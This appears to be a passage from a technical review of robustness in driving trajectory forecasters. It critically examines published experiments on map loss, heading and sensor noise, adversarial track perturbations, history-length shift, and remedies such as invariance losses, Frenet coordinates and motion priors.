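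The team called a neighbour helpful if adding it improved a likelihood-based score, then ran the forecasters with all neighbours, only the helpful ones, or none. The table shows minADE in metres, computed for the nuScenes models over their five most probable paths.

| Model and dataset | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
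| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop, Waymo interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Measured by minADE, harmful neighbours cancel 46% of the benefit of helpful ones in QEANet but only about 3% in MTR and EDA, so the paper's main claim that they nearly cancel it is an overstatement. The selection also exaggerates the harm, because the team used the true future to decide which neighbours had helped. A neighbour that shifts the forecast at random will help in about half of all cases, and keeping only those cases lowers the error even if the forecaster has no systematic fault.

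Jost and colleagues trained QEANet five times with different random starts, and the five copies agreed on which neighbours were helpful hardly more often than expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may come from neighbours whose effects are so small that their sign means little. Still, a diagnosis of one trained copy may not apply to the next, so these tests need several training runs.

### Removing or altering the road

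In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023), Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO simulated faults on Waymo data. They chose three faults they had seen when running forecasters in a real vehicle: a missing map, access to only the latest observation of each road user, and a 90-degree error in the target's last measured heading.

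They tested each forecaster on faulty data, then retrained it on the original data plus a copy with the same fault and tested it again. Each pair of numbers below is the minADE in metres before and after retraining.

| Model | Original data | No map | Latest observation only | Heading wrong by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (no map, no neighbours) | 5.16 | unaffected | 9.44 → 9.37 | 23.45 → 6.30 |
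| MotionCNN | 1.39 | 2.93 → 1.59 | 3.96 → 1.75 | 18.74 → 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.34 | 2.30 → 1.81 | 2.49 → 2.40 | 20.70 → 1.31 |

Deleting the map removes information and also gives the forecaster a kind of input that was absent from its training. Retraining without the map helps to separate these effects. MotionCNN's error rose by 1.54 m when the map was deleted, and retraining removed 1.34 m of that rise, so the lost information accounted for at most about 0.2 m. The rest came from the unfamiliar input. For MultiPath++, retraining removed about half of the 0.96 m rise. The rise in error before retraining therefore overstates how much both models depend on the map's information.

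Accuracy that stays the same when inputs are removed can also be misleading. Forecast-MAE did equally well on the reduced map in the common version of Argoverse 2, but according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), its network never used the removed features. We therefore can't tell from this result whether those features are useful.

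Predictions are harder to score when the road is altered than when it is removed, because the recorded path no longer fits the new road. But one can still check whether the predicted path stays on the altered road. *Path Diffuser* (2025) does this for a traffic generator, using bent roads from an earlier benchmark called Scene-Attack. One version of the generator, which describes each path with only a few numbers, often drew straight lines that left the road. Candidate paths laid out along the lane followed the bends. This suggests that the way a model represents paths can cause the failure even when the map input is correct. The evidence is thin, though, because generating traffic is a different task from forecasting.

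### Faults in the observed history

The heading test produced by far the largest errors in the TNO benchmark. All three learned forecasters did worse than assuming constant velocity, which had an error of 8.83 m. The errors come from how the data is prepared. Before forecasting, the software uses the target's last measured heading to rotate the scene so that the target points in a standard direction. If that heading is wrong by 90 degrees, the history, neighbours and map all turn by the same angle. The input still contains all the information, but it shows a car moving sideways, which never appeared in the training data.

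If it then predicts straight ahead as usual, a path of length $d$ ends at a distance of

$$2d\,\sin(\theta/2)$$

from the truth, where $\theta$ is the heading error. For a car that travels 40 m, this gives 57 m at 90 degrees and 3.5 m at 5 degrees.

After retraining, MultiPath++ had an error of only 1.31 m with the wrong heading. But the wrong heading was off by exactly 90 degrees in both training and testing, so the network only had to distinguish that case from a correct heading. Handling a heading that may be off by any angle is harder.

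Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that if simulated noise doesn't resemble the noise a vehicle encounters, the measured loss of accuracy will be wrong and a remedy based on it won't work on the road. They criticise earlier studies for adding Gaussian noise without justifying its size. Their own heading error is an extreme case inspired by real failures, but they don't report how often errors of that size occur.

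Another limit of retraining as a diagnosis is that a model may fail to recover even when its remaining inputs contain useful information. When only the latest observation was kept, retraining reduced MultiPath++'s error by just 0.09 m, from 2.49 to 2.40 m. MotionCNN reached 1.75 m from the latest observation, even though its image inputs don't include speeds, so MultiPath++ had failed to learn to use information that was still in the scene.

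The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* describes a related intervention: replacing a road user's history with a zero, average or random track. The resulting forecast indicates what the model would predict from the surroundings alone. A track of zeros looks like a parked car, so the choice of substitute can affect the result.

#### Noise in newer forecasters

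In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five transformers, including QCNet, DeMo and its successor DeMo++. The models were trained on Argoverse 2, whose tracks had been cleaned by offline processing. To simulate noise from the vehicle's own sensors, the team added errors that grew with distance, reaching a standard deviation of 0.14 m at 140 m. They added larger errors, of up to 2 m, for road users out of sight, because a vehicle can learn those positions only by radio from other vehicles, which may have misjudged their own location.

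Sensor noise alone raised DeMo++'s minADE by 41%, from 0.61 to 0.86 m, although Salehi and colleagues call the models relatively robust to it. Adding 2 m of radio noise raised the error to 2.46 m. Of the five models, Forecast-MAE was the most sensitive, and the two ranked lowest on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard were more sensitive than the other three.

Jost and colleagues found much smaller effects. Their two levels of Gaussian noise, 0.2 and 0.4, changed the errors of QEANet and LAformer by between 0.75% and 2.06%. One possible reason is the sampling rate. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the speed computed from two positions $\Delta t$ apart has an error of

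$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\Delta t}.$$

A position error of 0.4 m leads to a velocity error of 1.1 m/s in nuScenes, which has two positions a second, and 5.7 m/s in Argoverse 2, which has ten.

The TNO warning also applies to the radio noise, which appears to change independently from one reading to the next. At $\sigma=2$ m, that would make a parked car seem to move at 28 m/s between readings. But because the errors are independent, averaging 50 readings would reduce the error in the car's position to about 0.3 m. This may explain why a DeMo++ model retrained with noise had a minFDE of about 1.5 m even when the noise reached 5 m. A vehicle that misjudges its own location by 2 m will often be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, and averaging within one history can't remove that error. If a test used persistent errors, the original forecaster could lose less accuracy and retraining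 could help less.

### The most damaging change within a limit

Random noise shows what happens in typical cases. An adversarial attack instead searches for the change to the history that does the most harm while staying below a chosen size $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; e\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The search usually follows the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each observed position shifted slightly. Jost and colleagues cite several attacks from 2022 in which small changes to past tracks made collisions more likely.

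The main objection is that the altered track may be physically impossible. With ten readings a second, moving a single position by 0.25 m implies an acceleration of 50 m/s², about five times that of a car braking hard. A forecaster that fails on such a track is failing on motion no car could produce, though a faulty tracker might still report it.

Schumann and colleagues avoid this by changing the control actions (acceleration and steering) and computing the track from them. An extra 0.5 m/s² for one second also moves a car by 0.25 m, and any driver could do that. They attacked forecasters trained on German roundabouts, moving the tracks by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m. A driver who had really accelerated might have gone on to do something else, so they also limited how far the altered future could depart from the recorded one.

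The attack couldn't be run on FJMP, one of the models studied, because FJMP's data preparation prevents the gradient calculation. This doesn't make FJMP robust. A successful attack also doesn't show how often a harmful history occurs in traffic, so attacks are better for finding weaknesses than for explaining an observed rise in average error.

*TrajRS* (2026) works towards guarantees for pedestrian forecasts that cover changes to the histories of both the target and its neighbours. It distinguishes a guarantee for the best of several predicted paths from one for every path the model might predict. The second is more useful to a planner because it can't identify the best path in advance.

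### Poor paths or poor ranking

A forecaster can fail because none of its paths is close to the truth, or because it gives the closest one a low probability. The error of the top-ranked path splits accordingly:

$$e_{\text{top}}=\underbrace{e_{\text{best}}}_{\text{paths}}+\underbrace{(e_{\text{top}}-e_{\text{best}})}_{\text{ranking gap}} .$$

Salehi and colleagues report both errors for DeMo++. The values are minFDE in metres.

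| Noise | Best of six | Top-ranked | Ranking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 | 3.70 | 2.58 |
| Sensors only | 1.39 | 4.20 | 2.81 |
| Sensors and 0.5 m radio noise | 1.88 | 5.50 | 3.62 |
| Sensors and 1 m radio noise | 2.52 | 6.90 | 4.38 |
| Sensors and 2 m radio noise | 3.40 | 9.03 | 5.63 |

The top-ranked path's error rose by 5.33 m from no noise to the highest noise level. Poorer paths account for 2.28 m of that, and a wider gap between the errors of the top-ranked and best paths accounts for 3.05 m. Salehi and colleagues conclude from an example scene that noise also harms the ranking. The averages don't settle this, because some of the gap is unavoidable and it widens whenever the six paths spread further apart. The best path's error grew more in relative terms, tripling while the top-ranked path's error rose by a factor of 2.4.

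Comparing the top-ranked path with a random choice among the same six would correct for their spread. With $e_{\text{random}}$ as the average error of all six paths, one can define

$$\text{ranking skill}=1-\frac{e_{\text{top}}-e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{random}}-e_{\text{best}}} .$$

This number is 1 if the closest path always ranks first and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance. A fall under noise would be much better evidence of a ranking fault.

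Jost and colleagues found that LAformer produces good paths but often gives them low probabilities. Its best path out of ten had an average error of 0.948 m, better than QEANet's 1.053 m, but when only the five most probable paths counted, LAformer's error rose to 1.604 m and QEANet's only to 1.203 m. Removing all neighbours raised LAformer's error by 0.076 m with ten paths and by 0.309 m with five, so the model seems to use neighbours mainly to decide which path is likely.

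When Roelofs and colleagues deleted background road users, MultiPath++'s minFDE rose by 4.9% and its mAP, a score that depends on ranking, fell by 5.4%. Wayformer's minFDE rose by 4.4% but its mAP fell by only 1.3%, which suggests that its predicted paths got worse while its ranking stayed mostly intact.

### A history shorter than in training

Vehicles often detect a road user late and have to forecast from a short history. In *Adapting to Length Shift* (2024), Xu and Fu traced the resulting loss of accuracy to particular parts of the network. They trained AgentFormer, a transformer, on nuScenes with four observed positions, covering two seconds, and tested it with three positions and with two. For comparison, they trained a separate copy for each length. The table shows minADE over five paths, in metres. The last row is the FlexiLength Network, their repaired version.

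| Training | 2 positions | 3 positions | 4 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four positions only | 2.26 | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Separate model for each length | 2.02 | 1.93 | 1.86 |
| FlexiLength | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.83 |

With only two past positions as input, the original model's error rose by 0.40 m. The copy trained separately for short histories avoided 0.24 m of that increase, so most of it arose because the original model wasn't trained for short histories. FlexiLength avoided 0.34 m, so only about 0.06 m was due to the missing positions themselves.

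The first suspect was the positional encoding. A transformer has no built-in sense of order, so each observed position gets a tag that marks its place in time. In AgentFormer, the even-numbered entries $k$ of the tag at time step $t$ are

$$\tau^t(k)=\sin\!\left(\frac{t+H}{10000^{\,k/d}}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of observed positions and $d$ the length of the tag. The odd-numbered entries use a cosine. Because $H$ is part of the formula, shortening the history changes every tag. If the present is $t=0$, it has the number 4 in training and the number 2 in a test with two positions. In training, number 2 belonged to the position one second before the present. The network may then treat the latest position as if it were a second old.

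The second suspect was layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values $h$ to a standard range:

$$\text{output}=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

The network learns layer normalisation's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ for the values it sees in training. Xu and Fu trained copies of AgentFormer on histories of two, six and eight positions from the pedestrian dataset ETH-UCY, and found that the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ differed between the copies. This is limited evidence that normalisation causes the errors, because separately trained networks develop different internal values anyway. Standard layer normalisation also recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each new input, so only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can be poorly matched to it.

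FlexiLength repairs both parts. During training, it cuts each history to a short, a medium and a long version and passes all three through the same network. Almost all weights are shared, but each length has its own positional encoding and its own normalisation. Only the forecast from the long history is compared with the true future. The two others learn to match it:

$$\mathcal L=-\log P(Y\mid\psi_L)+\mathrm{KL}(D_L\,\|\,D_M)+\mathrm{KL}(D_L\,\|\,D_S).$$

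$D_L$, $D_M$ and $D_S$ are the predicted distributions for the three history lengths, and $\psi_L$ holds the parameters of $D_L$. At inference, the model uses the settings for the length closest to that of the available history. The changes increase AgentFormer's size only from 6.67 to 6.68 million parameters, though training takes longer.

Xu and Fu then removed one element of the repair at a time:

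| Version | 2 positions | 3 positions | 4 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FlexiLength | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.83 |
| Same positional encoding for all lengths | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Same normalisation for all lengths | 2.12 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| No matching to the long-history forecast | 2.23 | 1.98 | 1.85 |
| Separate weights for each length | 1.94 | 1.89 | 1.92 |

Both suspected parts matter. With a history of only two positions, sharing the encoding or the normalisation raised the error by about 0.2 m in each case, while removing the matching step raised it by 0.31 m. Sharing either part also made the model worse at the usual history length of four positions. These results show what a network needs to handle three history lengths at once, but they don't prove that the same parts caused the original model's loss of accuracy.

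In one of the paper's own comparisons, training the unmodified AgentFormer on histories of all three lengths reduced its error with two positions from 2.26 m to 1.98 m, most of the way to FlexiLength's 1.92 m. This adds to the doubt that positional encoding is the main cause. A more direct test would leave the original model untrained on short histories and correct only the position tags, so that the present is still numbered 4. If that reduced the error to near 2.0 m, positional encoding would be the main cause.

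The repair also worked on HiVT, which learns its tags instead of computing them from a formula. On Argoverse 1, HiVT's minADE with the shortest history fell from 1.23 to 0.81 m, compared with 0.92 m for a separately trained copy. However, the set-up is unclear because Xu and Fu report 30 observed and 30 predicted positions, while the dataset's five-second recordings contain only 50.

### Adapting one part at a time

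Another way to locate a fault is to let only one part of the network change and see whether accuracy recovers. Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, did this with adapters, small additions to a trained network. The original weights $W$ of a layer stay fixed, and the adapter adds a correction to the layer's output:

$$h_{\text{out}}=W h_{\text{in}}+B A\,h_{\text{in}} .$$

$A$ condenses the input to a few numbers, and $B$ turns them into the correction. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves as before. For a layer with 128 inputs and outputs, if $A$ condenses the input to three numbers, $A$ and $B$ together have 768 weights, compared with 16,384 in $W$. A few dozen examples can be enough to train them. When the team adapted a pedestrian forecaster to cyclists with 30 examples, adapters reduced the final error from 58 to 42 pixels in the drone images, while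 retraining the whole network reduced it to 46.

They then divided the encoder of Y-Net, a forecaster that uses images of the scene, into a part that processes the surroundings, a part that processes the target's past motion, and a fusion part that combines the two. They adapted different combinations of these parts, using 20 examples each time.

| Change | Best part to adapt | Effect of also adapting the other input's part |
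|---|---|---|
| Cars to trucks at the same junction | Past motion | Worse |
| Slow to fast cyclists at the same place | Past motion | Worse |
| Pedestrians at a new junction | Surroundings and fusion | Worse |

A second new junction gave the same result as the first. This makes sense, since trucks differ from cars mainly in speed, while a new junction changes where people can walk. The pattern suggests that a developer who can't explain a loss of accuracy could adapt one part of the model at a time and look for the cause in the part where adaptation helps most.

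It is less certain that the part that works best to retrain is the part that caused the errors. Kothari and colleagues knew what had changed before they tested, and they list the need for a person to choose the right part as a limitation. With only 20 examples, retraining a part may also work badly because it has too many weights to train. A later part of the network can also sometimes compensate for a fault in an earlier one. In the 2026 South Korean test of QCNet, updating only the decoder worked better than updating everything, but this doesn't show that the decoder was at fault. It may just have been easier to retrain with the data available.

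### From sensitivity to the cause of a loss

A forecaster can be very sensitive to a fault that rarely occurs. Losing the map raised MultiPath++'s error by 0.96 m, but if that happened in one scene out of 200, it would add only about half a centimetre to the average error. Sensor noise raised DeMo++'s error by 0.25 m and affects almost every scene. None of these studies reports how often these faults occur, and that information has to come from the vehicle's own records.

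Faults can also occur together. At roadworks, the map is out of date, cones hide other road users and people drive differently. Changing one input at a time will miss any loss of accuracy that arises only from the combination.

A developer can run a stronger test in the opposite direction by collecting cases where a forecaster failed on the road, repairing one input and running the forecaster again. If a cleaned track reduces the error, the live track was at least part of the cause. If the error stays high with a clean track, a complete map and a full history, changed behaviour or an unfamiliar scene becomes a more likely cause. The cleaning must use only sensor readings from before the forecast. Offline processing usually smooths a track using later readings as well, which would give the forecaster information about the future it has to predict.

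## Which changes to training and design reduce the loss?

Changing the training objective can discourage a forecaster from relying on cues that only work in the places it was trained in. A different coordinate system can make unfamiliar road shapes look more like familiar ones. To show that a remedy works for the stated reason, a test should change only the cause in question and compare the forecaster with and without the remedy. Few published tests do this cleanly.

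### Penalising cues that change from place to place

In crowded places, people block the camera's view, which makes tracks noisy, and they dodge each other, which makes paths curve. A forecaster can therefore learn to predict curved paths from noise, and this stops working when the tracking software improves. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, call such cues spurious, meaning that they correlate with the future path without causing it. Their remedy needs training data from several locations, kept separate instead of merged:

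$$\min_{\phi,g}\;\frac1K\sum_{e=1}^{K}\Big[R^e(\phi,g)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e(\phi,g)\rVert^2\Big].$$

$R^e$ is the average error at location $e$, $\phi$ is the encoder and $g$ is the decoder. The second term, the invariance loss, uses the gradient of each location's error with respect to the decoder. This gradient is zero when no small change to the decoder would reduce the error at that location, so the invariance loss is small only if one decoder suits every location.

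For example, let $y$ be how sharply a path curves, with an average $y^2$ of 1. A noise cue equals $y$ at one location and $2y$ at another, and the forecaster predicts $w$ times the cue. The best $w$ is 1 at the first location and 0.5 at the second. Ordinary training on the merged data gives $w = 0.6$, where the two gradients are −0.8 and +0.8 and cancel. The invariance loss uses the squared gradients, which don't cancel, so it still pushes the forecaster away from this cue and towards inputs whose best weight is the same at both locations. At a new location where the cue is $16y$, the ordinary forecaster would predict 9.6 times the true curvature.

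Liu and colleagues tested this on the ETH-UCY pedestrian data by adding an artificial noise reading to each observed position:

$$\sigma_t=\alpha(\gamma_t+1).$$

$\gamma_t$ is the squared change in the pedestrian's velocity over the next eight time steps, so the reading contains information about the future. STGAT, a pedestrian forecaster, was trained at four locations with $\alpha$ between 1 and 8, then tested at a fifth with values up to 64. At 64, the ordinary model's average error reached 3.0 m, about three times its error at familiar values. An earlier method that estimates and subtracts dataset bias had an error of about 2.5 m. With the invariance loss, the error rose far less, and a larger $\lambda$ made the model more stable.

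This test is controlled, but it changes more than the link between noise and curvature. ETH-UCY records a position every 0.4 seconds, so someone walking at 1.3 m/s moves 0.52 m per step, and a right-angle turn gives $\gamma=0.54$. At $\alpha=8$, the reading is 8 for walking straight and about 12 for the turn. At $\alpha=64$, it is 64 even for walking straight, so the ordinary model may have failed simply because it had never received such large numbers. Liu and colleagues only strengthened the cue. Reversing it, so that straight paths get the high readings, would break the link while keeping the readings in their familiar range.

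Without the artificial cue, the invariance loss reduced STGAT's error at one withheld location from 0.536 to 0.457 m. The standard deviation over five training runs with this loss was 0.054 m, so the gain is plausible but not certain. The test also does not show whether the training suppressed a spurious cue, or which one.

The invariance loss didn't help with a behaviour shift. Liu and colleagues simulated pedestrians who keep a minimum distance from each other, training on distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 m and testing on 0.6 m. The error was 0.192 with ordinary training and 0.191 with the invariance loss. This makes sense, because the loss discourages the model from using anything that varies between locations, including habits that affect where people go.

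A second encoder worked better. It reads a longer recording from the same environment that shows people's spacing, and passes this information to the forecaster. The error at 0.6 m fell to 0.112, and to 0.107 when the encoder was combined with the invariance loss. At 0.8 m, the combination still had an error of 0.221, compared with 0.309 for ordinary training. A behaviour shift requires this kind of extra input, but someone has to record traffic in the new town first.

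### Separating relevant features from irrelevant ones

Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, in *CaDeT*, apply a similar idea to driving without needing separate locations. Their network computes attention scores between a road user and its surroundings, then uses them twice with opposite signs:

$$\alpha_C=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \alpha_S=\text{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

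The softmax turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If three neighbours have scores of 2, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 in the causal set and 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71 in the spurious set. No one labels the neighbours in advance. The network has to find a division that makes the following objective small:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_C+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathcal L_{\text{all}}\mid \text{spurious features}=I_i\big].$$

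$\mathcal L_C$ is the error when the forecaster uses only the causal features. The second term measures how much the error varies as training repeatedly replaces the spurious features with altered versions $I_i$. For example, errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 under three replacements have a variance of 0.027. To keep the replacements realistic, the method shifts the features' means and standard deviations only about as much as they vary within a batch of training scenes. After training, the forecaster uses only the causal features.

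The most direct test of this idea is to delete the road users that annotators in *Causal Agents* considered irrelevant. The table shows minADE in metres on Waymo.

| Model | All road users | Irrelevant ones deleted | Average change per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.384 | 0.407 | 0.075 |
| CaDeT | 0.312 | 0.327 | 0.026 |

Removing irrelevant neighbours changed CaDeT's error per case by 8% of the original error and MTR's by 20%, so these neighbours affect CaDeT much less. But the average error rose by similar percentages, 5% for CaDeT and 6% for MTR. The main results don't include a test that removes relevant neighbours, so CaDeT may have become less sensitive to neighbours in general.

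The evidence on new cities is harder to interpret. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues trained on three of the six Argoverse 2 cities and tested on the other three. CaDeT's minADE was 0.638 m in this test, compared with 0.713 m when it was trained and tested on all six. Training on fewer cities shouldn't reduce the error, so the two test sets must differ in difficulty or something else must have changed. The error of Forecast-MAE, the comparison model, rose from 0.837 m with all six cities to 0.897 m on the new ones. But the same paper reports an error of 0.712 m for Forecast-MAE in another experiment, on what appears to be the same six-city validation data, so its numbers here may be too high.

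They also attacked both forecasters by altering the observed tracks. CaDeT's error rose from 0.701 to 0.841 m (20%) and Forecast-MAE's from 0.712 to 0.879 m (23%), although the paper's text gives the second rise as 30%. The robustness scores published with this test can't be right, because they use an average change per case of 0.087 m for CaDeT. The average size of the changes must be at least 0.140 m, the amount by which the average error rose.

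Removing parts of CaDeT showed how much each contributes to ordinary accuracy on Argoverse 2. The basic network had a minADE of 0.93 m, adding the two attention sets reduced it to 0.88 m, and the full method reached 0.71 m. Random replacements drawn from other road users gave 0.80 m. CaDeT is therefore more accurate overall, but the experiment doesn't show which part makes it less sensitive to irrelevant neighbours.

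*Curb Your Attention* (Jost et al., 2024) adjusts the attention weights directly. A separate network infers from past tracks which road users influence each other, and the forecaster's attention shifts towards those links. A sparsity penalty keeps the number of links small. The method leaves out links between road users and the map, so it can't correct a forecaster that relies on the wrong part of the road.

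### Measuring motion along the lane

A car that follows its lane at a steady speed is doing the same thing on a straight road and in a bend, but its coordinates are quite different. In *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023), the forecaster receives positions relative to the centre line of the lane instead. These Frenet coordinates consist of the distance $s$ along the centre line and the sideways distance $d$ from it. Maps store a centre line as a list of points $p^1,p^2,\dots$ If the nearest point $\tilde x_t$ to the car lies between $p^J$ and $p^{J+1}$, then

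$$s_t=\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}\lVert p^{j+1}-p^j\rVert+\lVert\tilde x_t-p^J\rVert,\qquad d_t=\pm\lVert x_t-\tilde x_t\rVert .$$

The sign of $d$ shows which side of the line the car is on, and $s$ starts from zero at the first observed position. Take a car that follows the centre line at 10 m/s, either on a straight road or through a left-hand bend with a radius of 20 m:

| Time | Straight road, ordinary coordinates | Bend, ordinary coordinates | Frenet coordinates on both |
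|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | (10, 0) | (9.6, 2.4) | (10, 0) |
| 2 s | (20, 0) | (16.8, 9.2) | (20, 0) |
| 3 s | (30, 0) | (20.0, 18.6) | (30, 0) |

A forecaster trained only on straight roads can therefore predict this car's path through the bend. The software then converts the predicted coordinates back. The match is exact only on the centre line. In this bend, a car driving 2 m inside the line advances along $s$ 11% faster than its real speed.

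To test the method, Ye and colleagues described 245,414 Argoverse 1 scenarios by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends. They grouped the scenarios into ten clusters and withheld three from training. The table shows minFDE in metres for four of the five forecasters, on withheld scenarios and on familiar ones.

| Model | Familiar | Withheld | Familiar, with Frenet | Withheld, with Frenet |
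|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN + map | 1.39 | 3.75 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

The split mainly changes road shape, and the remedy removes those differences, so this test comes closer than most to isolating the cause. It also lacks a local reference model, but the results partly make up for that. With Frenet coordinates, HiVT's error is only 1.9% higher on the withheld scenarios than on familiar ones, so the withheld scenarios can't be much harder. Most of the original 14.5% rise must therefore come from lack of preparation.

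The remedy raises HiVT's error by 0.03 m on familiar roads and lowers it by 0.12 m on unfamiliar ones. It therefore lowers average error if more than about 19% of scenes have unfamiliar road shapes. For LaneGCN the threshold is similar, at 16%, but error on unfamiliar roads falls by only 0.03 m. LaneGCN already uses the positions of centre lines relative to each other, which Ye and colleagues credit for its small loss of accuracy there. Newer forecasters such as QCNet also encode positions relative to lanes, so the remedy may help them less.

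Junctions are a problem because the method has to pick one centre line before it knows where the car is going. It compares the car's past track with each candidate line, first by distance and then by shape, and takes the best match. But the lines for going straight on and for turning usually share the same approach, so the past track fits both equally well until the car starts to turn. If the method picks the line with the 20 m radius bend and the car goes straight on for 30 m, a forecast that follows the chosen line will end 21 m from the car. The decoder can still predict the straight path, but only as an unusual swerve away from the line. Forecasting once for each candidate line would avoid the early choice but take more computation.

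Pedestrians often have no line to follow. If someone walks straight ahead where the same road bends away, their Frenet position is (9.3, 2.4) after 10 m and (15.7, 8.3) after 20 m, ignoring the sign of $d$. In these coordinates, a steady, straight walk looks like slowing down along the road and veering off it. The conversion can therefore add a dependence on road shape for pedestrians, even though it removes that dependence for cars. Ye and colleagues report no results for pedestrians. The SafeShift benchmark has since tried Frenet coordinates on dangerous scenes, a different kind of shift.

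### Starting from constant velocity

A forecaster trained where everyone walks at 1 m/s can learn that people move 4.8 m in 4.8 seconds, without learning that this distance depends on their speed. Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, prevent this by building the dependence in. Their forecaster begins with a motion prior, which is the path at constant velocity, and the network learns only a correction $r_t$:

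$$\hat y_t=y_0+t\,v_0+r_t .$$

$y_0$ and $v_0$ are the latest observed position and velocity. The prior is a fixed rule, so a narrow training set can't distort it. A second technique, Train-on-Best-Motion, rotates the constant-velocity path to several angles during training and uses the one closest to the true future path. When a pedestrian turns because of a wall, the network then no longer learns a correction that only applies beside that wall.

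Huang and colleagues trained on one ETH-UCY location at a time and tested on each of the other four, which makes 20 combinations. The table shows the average minADE over 20 predicted paths, in metres, with and without data augmentation, which adds rotated, mirrored and time-reversed copies of the training scenes.

| Model | Unchanged | Augmentation | Motion prior | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
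| SGCN | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The motion prior helped both models more than augmentation did. Earlier work had reported an error of 1.22 m for Social-STGCNN, but tuning the model's settings reduced this to 0.89 m. That 0.33 m gain is nearly as large as the 0.40 m gain from the motion prior, so a comparison with the published score would have made the prior's benefit look almost twice as large.

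To isolate speed as a cause, Huang and colleagues generated tracks of people moving at constant speeds from 0 to 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, a Social-STGCNN trained at one real location had an average error of 24.1 m. Augmentation reduced the error to 8.4 m. Adding the motion prior reduced it further to 2.1 m, and adding the rotated paths in training brought it to 1.7 m. This is good evidence that the forecaster hadn't learned how speed affects distance. But the constant-velocity rule is exactly right on these tracks, so the remaining 1.7 m comes from the learned correction.

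The correction seems to add little on real data too. Training Social-STGCNN only on the artificial constant-velocity tracks gave an error of 0.47 m over the 20 combinations, about half its error after training on a real location. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also reports 0.47 m, averaged over the same five locations, for an untrained rule that varies constant velocity at random. The motion prior's best result without augmentation was 0.44 m. The two studies may process the data differently, but any such comparison should include the untrained rule.

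The motion prior also helped Trajectron++, a forecaster trained on nuScenes, when Huang and colleagues tested it on Lyft, another driving dataset. The average error of a single predicted path over six seconds fell from 85 to 26 m, which is still far too large for planning. nuScenes records two positions a second and Lyft records ten, so a car at 10 m/s moves 5 m between positions in nuScenes but only 1 m in Lyft. A network that has memorised the usual step length in nuScenes will therefore predict paths that are far too long in Lyft. Converting both datasets to the same rate would address this mismatch directly and should come first.

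### Rules written by a language model

TrajEvo uses a large language model to write short Python programs that predict paths, and an evolutionary search to improve them. The finished forecaster contains no neural network. Each round runs the programs on recorded tracks and measures their squared error. The language model then combines pairs of programs, or alters a good one from the current or an earlier round. It also receives a count of how often each of a program's 20 predicted paths came closest to the actual path, which shows which parts of the program are useful. Zhao and colleagues report that a search takes about five minutes and costs about five cents.

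The resulting rules are easy to read. One predicts ten paths by averaging the person's latest velocities and adding noise in proportion to their speed. Five more paths curve, three avoid neighbours, and two slow down sharply.

Zhao and colleagues developed the rules on ETH-UCY and tested them unchanged on the Stanford Drone Dataset. They also trained the neural forecasters on ETH-UCY. The table shows minADE over 20 paths.

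| Method | ETH-UCY (metres) | Stanford Drone Dataset (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity with random variation | 0.47 | 16.28 |
| EigenTrajectory (neural) | 0.21 | 14.55 |
| TrajEvo | 0.35 | 12.59 |

TrajEvo's error was two thirds higher than EigenTrajectory's on the familiar dataset but 13% lower on the unseen one (7% lower at the final position). Zhao and colleagues claim in their introduction that TrajEvo improves on both simple rules and neural methods by over 20%, but their results support that figure only for the simple rules.

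This test used new places and a new camera angle, and it also gave positions in pixels instead of metres. A rule that scales its noise to the person's speed works in any unit, but a network trained on small numbers may fail on large ones, so the result partly depends on how the tracks were rescaled. The measure also favours a wide spread of guesses, because it counts only the best of 20. A planner would have trouble using 20 paths without probabilities.

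The result may not carry over to cars either. In a benchmark on Waymo data by Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, a constant-velocity model had more than six times the error of MultiPath++. Rules for cars would need to use lanes, traffic lights and right of way, which TrajEvo's pedestrian rules don't.

### Training on attacks and altered data

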